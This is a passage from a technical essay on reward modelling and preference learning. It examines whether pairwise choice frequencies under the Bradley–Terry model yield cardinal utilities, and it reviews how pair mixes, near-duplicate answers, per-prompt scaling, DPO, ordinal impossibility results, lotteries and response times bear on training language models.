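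In a full ranking, a decoy can change the order of two other answers, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* considers this kind of sensitivity particularly relevant to rankings of several answers. A single ranking also cannot contain a cycle, whereas the rater of the sky answers would produce one about 12 per cent of the time when judging the three pairs separately. Pairs taken from a ranking therefore make the rater look more consistent than separate judgements would, and a developer who treats them as separate judgements will overstate how much evidence there is.

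### How the mix of pairs changes the scores

Showing raters only pairs avoids the effects of larger sets, but the fitted scores can still depend on which pairs they see. Pukdee and colleagues, whose measure of connectivity appeared earlier, prove three results about this dependence. They start from data in which each record has a prompt, a winning answer and a losing answer, and they do not assume that anyone has a utility.

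The first result is a ratio condition. For a given prompt, let D(x, y) be the share of the data in which x beats y. The Bradley–Terry model fits exactly if and only if there is a positive function h such that, for every pair that occurs,

D(x, y) / D(y, x) = h(x) / h(y).

How often the pair appears affects D(x, y) and D(y, x) equally, so it cancels. If the condition holds, h is Luce's strength, and the scores that unlimited data would give don't depend on the mix of pairs.

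The second result is that the model fits if the winning and losing answers are independent draws, as in the earlier case of a strong and a weak language model. Pukdee and colleagues also prove a converse, that whenever the model fits, some process with independent draws would produce the same choice frequencies. For answers a, b and c with scores of 2, 1 and 0, one such process draws the loser evenly from the three answers and the winner with Luce's probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Then a beats c 0.665/0.090 = 7.4 times as often as c beats a, which matches the odds implied by the scores.

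The actual data need not come from such a process. If raters compare only a with b and b with c, any frequencies fit the model, even though a never appears with c and the draws are not independent. Dependence is therefore a reason to doubt the model, but it does not refute it. Pukdee and colleagues give the example of a developer who makes each winning answer by editing the losing one. The frequencies for such pairs may not agree with those for unrelated texts, as in the earlier typo example.

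The third result says what training finds when the model is false. With unlimited data, the fitted scores s minimise

Σ w(x,y) × KL(P(x,y), F(s(x) − s(y))),

where w(x,y) is the share of comparisons that involve x and y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the fitted frequency is from the true one and is zero only when they are equal. The scores are thus the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, but closeness counts most for the pairs that raters see most often.

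Three answers are enough to show the effect. Suppose b and c share most of their wording, so raters easily see that b is better and pick it 80 per cent of the time. Answer a is worded differently, and raters pick it over b 60 per cent of the time and over c 70 per cent. These frequencies violate the product rule, under which raters would pick a over c 86 per cent of the time. The table shows how the best-fitting scores change when only the mix of pairs varies.

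| Share of comparisons a–b, b–c, a–c | Score of a minus b | Score of b minus c | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.15 | 1.03 | 0.88 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.29 | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| 45%, 10%, 45% | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 10%, 45%, 45% | −0.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

In the last row, b scores higher than a, although raters pick a over b 60 per cent of the time. Few of the comparisons are between a and b, so their scores depend mainly on how often raters pick each over c. Collecting more data with the same mix of pairs would not change any row, because the scores are already calculated as if the data were unlimited.

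### Whether fixed, well-spread pairs are enough

To solve this, a developer might fix the mix of pairs, for instance by showing every pair equally often. The target of the fit is then well defined, and two datasets with the same answers and frequencies would give the same scores.

An experiment by Pukdee and colleagues supports this. They simulated 16 answers whose choice frequencies did not follow the Bradley–Terry model, so no scores could reproduce them exactly. They then trained a network on up to 131,072 comparisons, with a fixed way of drawing pairs. With more comparisons, the scores settled near the best approximation, and their typical error relative to it fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The predicted frequencies were still wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points when the true frequencies did follow the model.

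A fixed mix of pairs also requires a fixed set of answers. Suppose 60 per cent of raters want a short answer and rank a first, while the rest want detail and rank a last. Both b and c are detailed, and 75 per cent of all raters prefer b to c. When every pair appears equally often, the fitted scores put a above b by 0.07. If the developer adds a reworded copy of c, which raters treat as equal to c, and again shows every pair equally often, the scores put b above a by 0.11. The order changes because b wins 75 per cent of its comparisons with the copy, which raises its overall win rate, while a's stays at 60 per cent.

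Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit can change in this way however close the copy is to the original. In their case study, one language model wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of rater, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. On the original data, descriptions focused on romance scored highest on average, but adding near-duplicates put descriptions focused on art first. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that the case study doesn't show how common the problem is with real raters.

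Their remedy is to weight each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. A near-duplicate then takes most of its weight from the answer it resembles, so the total for the two barely changes. In the example above, halving the weights of c and its copy restores the original scores. In the Paris study, weighting kept the average scores for the three topics roughly the same when the near-duplicates were added.

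The developer must still decide what counts as a possible answer and how to measure closeness. Procaccia and colleagues suggest using the distance between embeddings, and they assume that raters value close answers almost equally. That assumption can fail when a single word matters. "Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize" and "Oppenheimer never won a Nobel Prize" may have similar embeddings, but a rater who knows the facts will value them very differently. If training changes what the language model writes, the next round of comparisons will also include new answers. A carefully balanced design can then still produce a different approximation in each round, even if the developer keeps all the old answers in use.

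How much the mix matters depends on how badly the Bradley–Terry model fits. For the rater of the sky answers, whose frequencies of 0.78, 0.70 and 0.89 almost satisfy the product rule, t stays between 0.39 and 0.41 under every mix of the three pairs. For the frequencies in the table, t can range from 0.52 to 1.64. A developer can measure this sensitivity by refitting the scores with different weights on the pairs already collected.

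## Comparing values across prompts, and what training needs

A developer trains one reward model on comparisons from thousands of prompts. Raters compare two answers about the sky, or two birthday poems, but almost never an answer about the sky with a poem. Even if these comparisons determine a cardinal utility for the answers to each prompt, they may not put the utilities for different prompts on a common scale, although the reward model's scores look like a single scale.

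### A free constant and a free unit for each prompt

Write u(x,y) for the utility of answer y to prompt x. Raters pick y over another answer y′ to the same prompt with frequency

P(y,y′ | x) = F(u(x,y) − u(x,y′)).

Now add a constant c(x) to the utility of every answer to prompt x, using a different constant for each prompt. The difference becomes

(u(x,y) + c(x)) − (u(x,y′) + c(x)) = u(x,y) − u(x,y′),

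so no frequency changes. With a thousand prompts, the data leave a thousand constants free. Liu and colleagues therefore advise developers either to fix the constants by convention or to read the scores only through the comparisons they imply.

If noise differs between prompts, each prompt also has its own unit. Let k(x) measure how reliably raters judge answers to prompt x. (Earlier sections called this β, which has another meaning below.) Then

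P(y,y′ | x) = F(k(x) × (u(x,y) − u(x,y′))),

and fitting the usual formula gives scores r(x,y) = k(x)u(x,y) + c(x). As with raters who differ in care, the frequencies identify only the product of k(x) and u(x,y). This doesn't affect t within a prompt. But suppose a better sky answer and a better poem are each worth 1, and raters judge facts with k = 2 and poems with k = 1. They pick the better sky answer 88 per cent of the time and the better poem 73 per cent, so the scores make the first improvement look twice as valuable.

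Sun and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't require both answers to come from the same prompt. They recommend comparisons across prompts because the average gap in reward is larger, which makes raters' choices more accurate. Such comparisons would also determine the constants. If raters picked a certain sky answer over a certain poem 73 per cent of the time, the sky answer would score 1 higher.

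Comparisons across prompts could even reveal unequal noise, because it would make the product rule fail for two sky answers and a poem. However, a rater who compares a sky answer with a poem may judge only how well each fulfills its own prompt. The rater would then choose a perfect answer to a trivial question over a slightly flawed answer to an urgent one. Comparing bundles of answers avoids this problem, because the rater chooses which improvement to have.

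### What each use of the scores requires

How the developer uses the scores determines whether the free constants and units matter. In the table, a bent scale means applying the same increasing but curved function, such as the exponential, to every score.

| Use of the scores | A constant for each prompt | One unit for all prompts | A unit for each prompt | A bent scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of several answers to a prompt | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
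| Keeping the highest-scoring answers from many prompts | Changes the result | No effect | Changes the result | No effect |
| Training with a penalty for leaving the original model | No effect | No effect if the penalty changes too | Changes the result | Changes the result |
| Choosing between whole models by average score | No effect | No effect | Changes the result | Changes the result |

The first use is called best-of-N sampling, which *RewardBench 2* (2025) distinguishes from training because the language model doesn't change. Scores of (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 10) for c, b and a always lead to the same choice, so a developer who uses the scores only this way doesn't need cardinal utility.

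Developers also use reward models to select examples for further training. Keeping the best answer to each prompt again requires only a ranking, but keeping the best answers from a pool of many prompts requires scores that are comparable across prompts. Suppose three sky answers score 0, 1 and 2, and three poems score 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. A developer who keeps the top three gets two poems and one sky answer. Adding 3 to the score of every sky answer fits the comparisons equally well, but now the developer keeps all three sky answers, including the wrong one.

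Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much such constants matter. They used 378 prompts with four answers each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models each selected the 30 per cent of answers they scored highest, and these had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then subtracted a constant from the scores for each prompt, equal to the average score of a separate set of answers to that prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33.

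The original constants therefore carried useful information, even in the three reward models trained on pairwise preferences. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't depend on these constants, so their useful values presumably came from features shared across prompts. For example, a network that has learned to score accurate answers highly will give high scores to all the answers to a prompt if they are all accurate. This may work well in practice, but the comparisons don't guarantee it.

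In another experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models directly on ratings. Some had to match the average rating for each prompt, while others learned only the differences within prompts. At the larger of two sizes, the models that learned the averages chose answers rated 0.12 higher when selecting across prompts, but they ordered slightly fewer pairs correctly within prompts (75.3 against 76.1 per cent). Testing reward models only on answers to the same prompt can therefore favour the one that is worse at selecting across prompts.

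### Training with a penalty

The usual training objective rewards a language model for high scores and penalises it for moving away from the original model. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) the probability under the original model. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

Σ π(y|x) × [r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))],

where the sum runs over all possible answers and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty term adds up to β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models.

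Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the best possible model. First define

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) and π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities π* add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). If we substitute this into the objective, π_ref cancels and leaves

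β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*).

Z(x) doesn't depend on the model we choose, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. The best model is therefore π*, or

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

The effect of changing the scores is easiest to see in the odds of one answer against another:

π(y|x) / π(y′|x) = π_ref(y|x) / π_ref(y′|x) × exp((r(x,y) − r(x,y′))/β).

Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the differences between them. Multiplying every score by k has no effect if the developer also multiplies β by k, so the choice of a common unit doesn't matter. But multiplying the scores for one prompt by k(x) has the same effect as dividing β by k(x) for that prompt alone, and a single β can't undo this. Nor can it undo a nonlinear transformation of the scores, which changes some differences more than others.

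The next table applies the formula to the three sky answers, assuming the original model gives each a third of the time.

| Scores of c, b and a | β | Probability of c | Probability of b | Probability of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2) | 1 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| (7, 8, 9) | 1 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| (0, 2, 4) | 2 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| (0, 1, 10) | 1 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.9998 |
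| (0, 1, 10) | 5 | 0.104 | 0.127 | 0.769 |

The scores (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 10) rank the answers identically, but with β = 1 the trained model gives the best answer two thirds of the time with the first scores and almost always with the second. Raising β to 5 for the second scores brings the probability of a closer to its value in the first row, but leaves b only slightly more likely than c. The trained model therefore depends on t, so a developer who knows only the ranking doesn't know which of these models to aim for.

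A rater who follows Luce's axiom would also pick each answer from all three with the probabilities in the first row. When β is 1 and the original model gives the answers equal probability, the randomness in the raters' choices carries over to the trained model's answers. Less consistent raters produce smaller gaps between scores, so the trained model gives the worse answers more often unless the developer lowers β.

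Unequal noise between prompts has a similar effect. In the earlier example, the better sky answer and the better poem were each worth 1 more than the worse version, but their scores were higher by 2 and 1 respectively. If the original model gives the better and worse versions equally often, then after training with β = 1 it gives the better sky answer 88 per cent of the time and the better poem 73 per cent. If the scores had a common unit, the two percentages would be equal.

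Some algorithms deliberately give each prompt its own unit. Group relative policy optimization, which *RewardBench 2* lists among the methods that use reward models, has the language model write a group of answers to each prompt. The original version subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Scores of (0, 1, 2) for one prompt and (0, 0.1, 0.2) for another both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). The division discards the tenfold difference between the two prompts' gaps, even if the reward model measured it correctly.

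Direct preference optimization (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, relies on the freedom to choose the constant added to the rewards for each prompt. It needs no separate reward model because it scores an answer by β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π_ref is the original model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that among all rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one has this form, provided that the original model gives every answer some probability.

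This convention makes DPO scores a poor guide to quality across prompts. With true rewards (0, 1, 2) and β = 1, the best answer, a, scores 0.69 if the original model gives all three answers equally often. If the original model gives a 90 per cent of the time and splits the rest evenly between b and c, a scores only 0.08. Its quality is the same in both cases, but in the second, training has less room to make it more likely.

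### An impossibility theorem for ordinal data

The formula for π* describes one training objective. Whitfill and Slocum, in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, ask whether any method could always find the best model from ordinal data. Their theorem has three premises:

- The developer has a preference over whole models, each of which assigns every prompt a probability distribution over answers. This preference is complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Independence here means that mixing two models with the same third model, in the same proportions, does not reverse the preference between them.
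- The data show which of two answers to the same prompt the developer prefers, for any number of pairs. They contain no noise and no measure of strength.
- The method must find the best available model for every possible preference and every possible set of available models. In practice, the network's design and the penalty for leaving the original model limit which models are available.

No method can meet this requirement. To prove it, Whitfill and Slocum consider two models that differ on only two prompts. Suppose one model gives a correct sky answer and a dull poem, while the other gives a wrong sky answer and a charming poem. One developer values the correct sky answer at 10 and the charming poem at 1, and another values them at 1 and 10. Both developers agree about which sky answer and which poem is better, so their data are identical. Any method must therefore return the same model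 for both, and that model will be wrong for one of them.

The premises about the developer's preference imply that a utility of the form

Σ Σ π(y|x) r(x,y)

represents it, where the sums run over all prompts and answers. Whitfill and Slocum obtain this result from the theory of expected utility, with prompts in the role of uncertain states of the world. They also prove that r is unique up to one common unit and a constant for each prompt. The sum counts each prompt once, so r has to include how common or important the prompt is. Ordinal data leave the constants free, which does no harm here, but they also leave open how much an improvement on one prompt is worth compared with an improvement on another.

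Despite the theorem, ordinal data are enough to identify the best model if one available model gives the best answer to every prompt. Difficulties arise when improving some answers means making others worse. Whitfill and Slocum argue that this happens in practice. When they followed 100 held-out examples during a DPO run, the average error fell, but 27 per cent ended with a higher error than they started with. Some of these increases could be due to chance or poor generalisation, so the experiment doesn't establish how many trade-offs were unavoidable.

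The theorem also does not cover repeated noisy choices, which contain more information than a ranking. If every prompt had the same known link function and the same noise, the first developer would choose the better sky answer more consistently than the better poem, and the second would do the reverse. These choice frequencies would determine all the utility gaps in a common unit, which is enough to choose between whole models.

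But the impossibility returns if the noise can differ between prompts. Suppose both developers choose the better sky answer 88 per cent of the time and the better poem 73 per cent, so the log-odds are about 2 and 1. The first developer's values of 10 and 1 fit these figures if k is 0.2 for the sky prompt and 1 for the poem. The second developer's values of 1 and 10 also fit them if k is 2 for the sky prompt and 0.1 for the poem. The developers want different models, but their identical choice frequencies again lead to the same one.

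In Whitfill and Slocum's proof, the two developers can even agree about every gamble between answers to the same prompt. So a complete cardinal utility for each prompt would not be enough without a common unit across prompts. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that frequencies can supply that unit, and instead ask raters how much they would pay for each improvement.

### Matching the data to the use

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test of whether data are sufficient for a given use. The data are sufficient if any two rewards that would produce them always lead to the same result in that use. The two developers' data are not sufficient for choosing between models, because the developers produce the same data but need different models.

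Skalse and colleagues study an agent that makes a sequence of decisions and receives a reward at each step. Earlier researchers had shown that a change called potential shaping never alters which policies are best. For an action a that leads from situation s to situation s′, it replaces the reward R with

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount on later rewards and Φ can be any function of the situation that is zero at the end of the sequence. If the agent only answers one prompt and then stops, s is the prompt and Φ(s′) is zero. Potential shaping then just subtracts a constant for each prompt.

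An agent that always takes the best action behaves the same under many other changes to the reward. With a single answer to each prompt, the scores of b and c could even swap as long as a still scored highest. Skalse and colleagues also consider policies that choose better actions more often but not always. Penalised training produces similar policies when the original model is equally likely to give any answer. If the degree of randomness is fixed, these policies stay the same only under potential shaping and changes that do not affect an action's average reward. Changing the reward's unit or transforming it nonlinearly generally alters them.

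Skalse and colleagues find, in agreement with the theorems on choice frequencies, that noisy comparisons can reveal cardinal information, but they caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Their model also assumes that the noise is the same for every comparison and that the rater can compare sequences that start from different situations. Comparisons limited to one prompt at a time leave more of the reward undetermined.

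They also note that ordinal data are not enough when the results of actions depend on chance, even if the agent always takes the best action. Suppose an AI agent can repair part of a program safely (b), or attempt a full repair that succeeds with probability p (a) and otherwise breaks the program (c). The attempt is worthwhile only if p is greater than t. If p is 30 per cent, the agent should repair part of the program when the utilities of (c, b, a) are (0, 1, 2), but attempt the full repair when they are (0, 1, 10). The agent therefore needs to know t even with no penalty and only one task.

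A reward that is good enough for one environment may also fail in another. Suppose raters judge the agent's plans before seeing the results, while attempts at a full repair succeed half the time. Raising the reward for success by 1 and lowering the reward for failure by 1 doesn't change the average value of an attempt, so the raters' choices can't rule out this change. If a better agent later succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the same change raises the value of an attempt by 0.8 and could make the agent take a risk that the raters would reject.

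## Whether choice frequency measures strength of preference

Suppose one rater's choices satisfied every condition in the earlier sections. The Bradley–Terry model would fit the frequencies, the other answers on the screen would make no difference, and the scores would be unique apart from their zero and unit. For the rater of the sky answers, the muddled answer b would score 40% of the way from the wrong answer c to the clear answer a (t = 0.40). Meeting these conditions would still leave open what the 0.40 measures.

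A cardinal utility might measure how easily the rater tells the answers apart, how much better one answer feels than another, what risk the rater would run to get it, or how much it benefits the person who reads it. If t is the position of b on a scale from c at 0 to a at 1, one rater could have a different t for each measure without contradiction. The choice frequencies give t = 0.40. Asked for marks out of ten, the same rater might give c, b and a marks of 0, 8 and 10, so that t = 0.8. The rater might also prefer b to a gamble between a and c unless the chance of a was above 90 per cent, so that t = 0.9. A pupil who needs only the right fact for a test benefits as much from b as from a, so t = 1.

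### Cardinal within a format

Baccelli and Mongin call a utility absolutely cardinal if it is unique up to a positive affine transformation in any form of representation. Choice frequencies give only relative cardinality, because differences of scores and ratios of strengths describe the same choices. Expected utility is also only relatively cardinal, though economists have often taken it to be stronger, because its exponential ranks gambles in the same order. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that decision theory will ever produce a utility with the standing of a temperature scale.

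The scale used for utilities matters when someone adds or averages them. Batley (2007), in *On ordinal utility, cardinal utility, and random utility*, describes a person who makes the same choice five times. One option is worth 3 each time. The other is worth 1 on three occasions and 4 on two, so the person picks it twice. Raising all the values to the fourth power changes none of the five choices, but it changes which option has the higher average. The first option averages 3 against 2.2 with the original values, and 81 against 103 with the fourth powers.

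Batley concludes that economists may use cardinal utility as a working tool for such choices, provided they draw only ordinal conclusions. He finds that economists break this rule in some estimates of how much consumers gain from a change. Training a language model to raise its average reward also goes beyond ordinal conclusions.

Baccelli and Mongin don't object to relative cardinality in itself. They ask whether the evidence consists of genuine choices, and whether the theorem's conditions concern differences in preference. Choice frequencies pass the first test but, in their view, fail the second, because the quadruple condition is stated only in terms of frequencies. In addition, economists and psychologists developed the theory of such choices for people who have no settled ranking, or who have one but sometimes slip when acting on it. It would be strange to derive an exact scale of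 preference from how often a person slips.

### Answers that always win

The most serious objection to frequency as a measure of strength concerns options that never lose. Davidson and Marschak imagine a person who always takes six cents over five, and always takes $5,000 over nothing. Both frequencies are 1, so a utility of differences would require

u(6¢) − u(5¢) = u($5,000) − u($0),

which they call "intuitively absurd". Their theorem avoids the problem by assuming that no option in the set always beats another. But people always take more money over less, so the assumption rules out any set that contains two different sums. It also rules out two bundles of goods if one has more of something and no less of anything else. Davidson and Marschak considered making an exception in the definition for frequencies of 0 and 1. They had not worked out the axioms this would need, and they suspected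 that the task was not trivial. Such an exception would in any case leave both gaps unmeasured.

Whitfill and Slocum raise the same objection to training data in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. In one pair, two answers are identical except that one has an obvious spelling error. In another, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Raters pick the better answer nearly 100 per cent of the time in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the two improvements equal weight. If one language model corrects the medical advice and another polishes the answers to two harmless prompts, the second wins two of the three comparisons. But in their illustration the medical correction is worth 100 and each polished answer 0.2, so the first model is far better.

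### Whether intermediate answers bridge the gap

A defender of frequencies can reply that intermediate answers can divide a large gap into steps small enough to measure, so nobody has to compare the two extremes directly.

Dividing the gap into smaller steps doesn't work for money, because people always choose the larger amount, even when the choice is between five cents and five and a half. Other goods could serve as intermediate options if the person sometimes chose them over five cents and sometimes didn't. But the set would still contain five cents and six cents, and the theorem requires that the set have no pair in which one option is always chosen, even if no one tests that pair.

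Estimating the distance between two options by comparing each with a third can also give the wrong answer. Baccelli and Mongin retell a case that the decision theorist Leonard Savage put to Luce. A boy wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, leaning slightly towards the pony. He also wavers between the pony and a better bicycle, leaning slightly towards the bicycle. But he takes the better bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitation. Suppose he leans each way 52 per cent of the time. From his choices involving the pony, the Bradley–Terry model puts the two bicycles 0.16 apart and predicts that he will pick the better one 54 per cent of the time, but he picks it every time. Luce and Suppes acknowledged that they could not fully answer this objection. A utility of differences could still fit these three frequencies by placing the pony halfway between the bicycles, but the frequencies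 violate the product rule. Adding up log-odds therefore works only for sets of answers that satisfy that rule.

Suppose that choice frequency does measure strength of preference. An experimenter writes a series of answers that goes from the dangerous medical advice to the sound advice in four steps, and the rater picks the better of any two neighbours 73 per cent of the time. Adding up the log-odds of the steps gives a total difference in utility of 4. A second series improves the wording of a harmless answer in ten small steps, and the rater picks the better neighbour 62 per cent of the time, which gives a total of 4.9. Every gap is finite and the frequencies are consistent with one another, yet by this measure improving the wording matters more than removing the danger.

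The ladders measure how reliably the rater notices each change. A rater who knew less medicine might pick the safer neighbour only 55 per cent of the time, which would shrink the first ladder to 0.8 even though the advice was just as dangerous. Adding intermediate answers therefore keeps the scores finite but doesn't show that they measure importance.

Choice frequencies do follow another measure of preference when the options are alike. In *Time will tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer describe a 1951 experiment in which Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered people bets. Mosteller and Nogee estimated each person's utility for money from the bets that person accepted about half the time, then looked at the remaining choices. People didn't always choose the option with the higher utility, but they chose it more often as the difference in utility grew. Frequencies may also be a reasonable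 guide to strength of preference among answers to a single prompt, if the answers differ in similar ways. The experiment gives no reason to expect the same when one pair of answers differs by a typo and another by a dangerous dose.

### Graded ratings

The simplest alternative is to ask raters how strong each preference is. If a rater uses the grades consistently, they put the utility gaps in order, so enough answers would narrow t as the order of the frequencies did. Treating the grades as numbers also assumes that they are evenly spaced. Whitfill and Slocum object that five out of five does not mean five times as good as one out of five.

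Kaufmann tested grades of preference strength without assuming that they are evenly spaced. The method, ResponseRank, sorts comparisons by strength within a group, such as the comparisons one rater made, and trains a reward model so that its score gaps tend to follow that order. The test used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers supplied four judgements of each pair and called each preference slight or clear. With these labels, ResponseRank's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, was 0.6 percentage points higher than the Bradley–Terry method's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

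Sorting the pairs by how many of the four raters agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points. But agreement among raters is itself a choice frequency, pooled over people, so this result can't show that choice frequencies measure strength of preference. RewardBench 2 also tests only whether a reward model scores the right answer highest, which a model can do even if the gaps between its scores are wrong.

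A slider lets raters give finer grades than a few verbal labels do. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) found that robots learned better overall from sliders than from simple comparisons, though users found the comparisons slightly but consistently easier. Reading a slider as a cardinal scale assumes that equal distances along it represent equal differences in value for every pair the rater judges.

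### Lotteries

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how choices between gambles can determine a utility. If a person's choices satisfy their axioms, the person ranks gambles by expected utility, and the utility is unique up to a positive affine transformation within that format. To find t, an experimenter offers b for certain, or a gamble that gives a with probability p and otherwise c, and raises p until the rater switches to the gamble. At that point

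u(b) = p × u(a) + (1 − p) × u(c),

so t equals p.

Choices between even-chance gambles are enough to show which of two utility differences is larger, as in the wagers that Davidson and Marschak offered their students. Debreu (1958), in *Cardinal Utility for Even-chance Mixtures of Pairs of Sure Prospects*, treated gambles of this kind. They work even when one answer in each pair always wins. For example, a rater could choose between two coin tosses, one giving either the sound medical advice or the text with the typo, and the other giving either the dangerous advice or the clean text. Picking the first toss shows that the medical correction matters more to the rater than fixing the typo, which no number of choices within the two pairs could reveal.

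The rater must regard the two results of the toss as equally likely and have no preference between them. This was harder to arrange than Davidson, Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel expected in the 1950s. As Baccelli and Mongin recount, people seemed to care whether a coin landed heads or tails and whether a die came up odd or even, so the experimenters used a die engraved with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ. In their theoretical work, Davidson and Suppes also left out options without risk, because a like or dislike of gambling could distort comparisons between a gamble and a certainty.

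The usual objection is that such a utility describes attitudes to risk. A rater who demands a 90 per cent chance of the clear answer may find the muddled one nearly as good, or may dislike gambling. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern only choices between gambles, so we can't use them to tell which explanation is right. Baccelli and Mongin point out that further axioms could connect risk with strength of preference, but anyone who used those axioms would have to argue that they are plausible.

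For training, the developer may need utilities that reflect an attitude to risk. A language model that gives output a or output c with equal probability is a gamble, and training ranks such gambles by their average score. The remaining difficulty is that raters and developers may consider risk at different scales. A rater who imagines one reader receiving the wrong answer may be very cautious, while a developer who serves millions of prompts may care only about how often wrong answers occur.

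### Choosing which answer to improve

Baccelli and Mongin find that only one of Suppes's kinds of evidence, choices between exchanges, passes both their tests. In such a choice, the rater starts with the dangerous medical advice and the text with the typo, and may replace one of them with its better version. The choice shows which improvement the rater prefers without a gamble, and the axioms directly concern differences in preference.

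An experimenter might also want to compare changes for the worse, which no one would choose freely. Baccelli and Mongin reply that forcing the choice is no stranger than other instructions in experiments. The experimenter can also avoid forcing it, because the theorems already include an axiom that undoing the larger improvement is the larger loss. Raters still need a reason to answer truthfully, and the method has little history of use. In 1965 Luce and Suppes knew of no experiment that had tried to measure utility differences this way.

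An exchange is also a choice between two bundles, one with sound advice and a typo, the other with dangerous advice and clean text. It therefore relies on the independence condition from Debreu's theorem for factors, so raters must value correcting one answer the same whatever state the other is in. They may also choose inconsistently when two improvements are close in value, but the result doesn't use the rate of inconsistency as its unit.

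### Response times

People usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use this to measure strength without asking the rater for anything more. They rely on a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for one answer builds up over time τ as

E(τ) = rτ + B(τ),

where r is the difference in reward and B is random noise. The rater picks the first answer if E reaches a barrier at +h, and the second if it reaches −h. For r other than zero, the model gives

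P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2hr)) and average time = h × tanh(hr) / r.

The choice frequencies follow the Bradley–Terry model. If we count a choice of the first answer as 1 and a choice of the second as −1, the average choice is tanh(hr). Dividing this average by the average time gives r/h. The table shows the case h = 1.

| Difference in reward | Frequency of choosing the better answer | Average decision time |
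|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 99.9994% | 0.17 |

The choice frequencies for differences of 3 and 6 are practically the same, but the response time for 6 is half as long. Sawarni and colleagues prove that when reward is a weighted sum of features, the error of estimates from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method grows only polynomially. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies the same kind of model to a system that must infer a new rater's preferences from a few examples. It finds that choices alone are not enough in general, and that adding response times makes the inference possible.

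Both results depend on the barrier and on the time spent reading. A rater who takes more care over medical questions has a higher barrier for them, and doubling the barrier halves the estimated difference. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat the time needed to take in two images as constant, but that for language it can depend on the text. Their preference experiments used images.

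The larger difficulty is that r still measures how quickly evidence builds up. A rater spots an obvious typo at once but may need minutes to notice a dangerous dose, so response times could make the preference against the typo look stronger. Using response times removes the ceiling on choice frequencies, but it still doesn't separate how easy a difference is to see from how important it is.

*Time will tell* assumes only that a rater decides faster when they perceive a larger difference on that occasion, and it needs no formula for the noise. Suppose a rater perceives answer a as better by 1 on 60 per cent of occasions, and answer b as better by 4 on the rest. The rater picks a more often, but b is better by 1 on average. Response times reveal this because the rater is quicker when picking b. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer prove that a is at least as good on average if, within every time limit,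 the rater has picked a at least as often as b.

They also show how to compare the sizes of two gaps when the noise is symmetric. If a rater picks z over x with frequency p, the right figure to compare is the response time within which the rater makes a share (1 − p)/p of the choices of z, not the average or median response time. For p = 0.8, that is the time within which the fastest quarter of those choices are made, and for p = 0.6, the fastest two thirds. With symmetric noise, the perceived difference exceeds twice the true gap as often as it falls below zero, so this figure is the time the rater takes when the perceived difference is twice the true gap. If it is longer for z and x than for z and y, the gap between z and x is smaller. Alos Ferrer and Garagnani (2025), in *Who Likes It More?*, use response times to recover the preferences of groups from surveys and to estimate biases in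 the responses.

Evidence from real judgements of text is discouraging so far. Kaufmann compared response times only within the same rater and between texts of similar length, and still found that they did not indicate strength of preference in MultiPref. The raters had to grade and justify each preference, which may have hidden any relationship between the two. In simulations, where response times did depend on utility, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry method with 61 to 83 per cent of the data.

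### Willingness to pay

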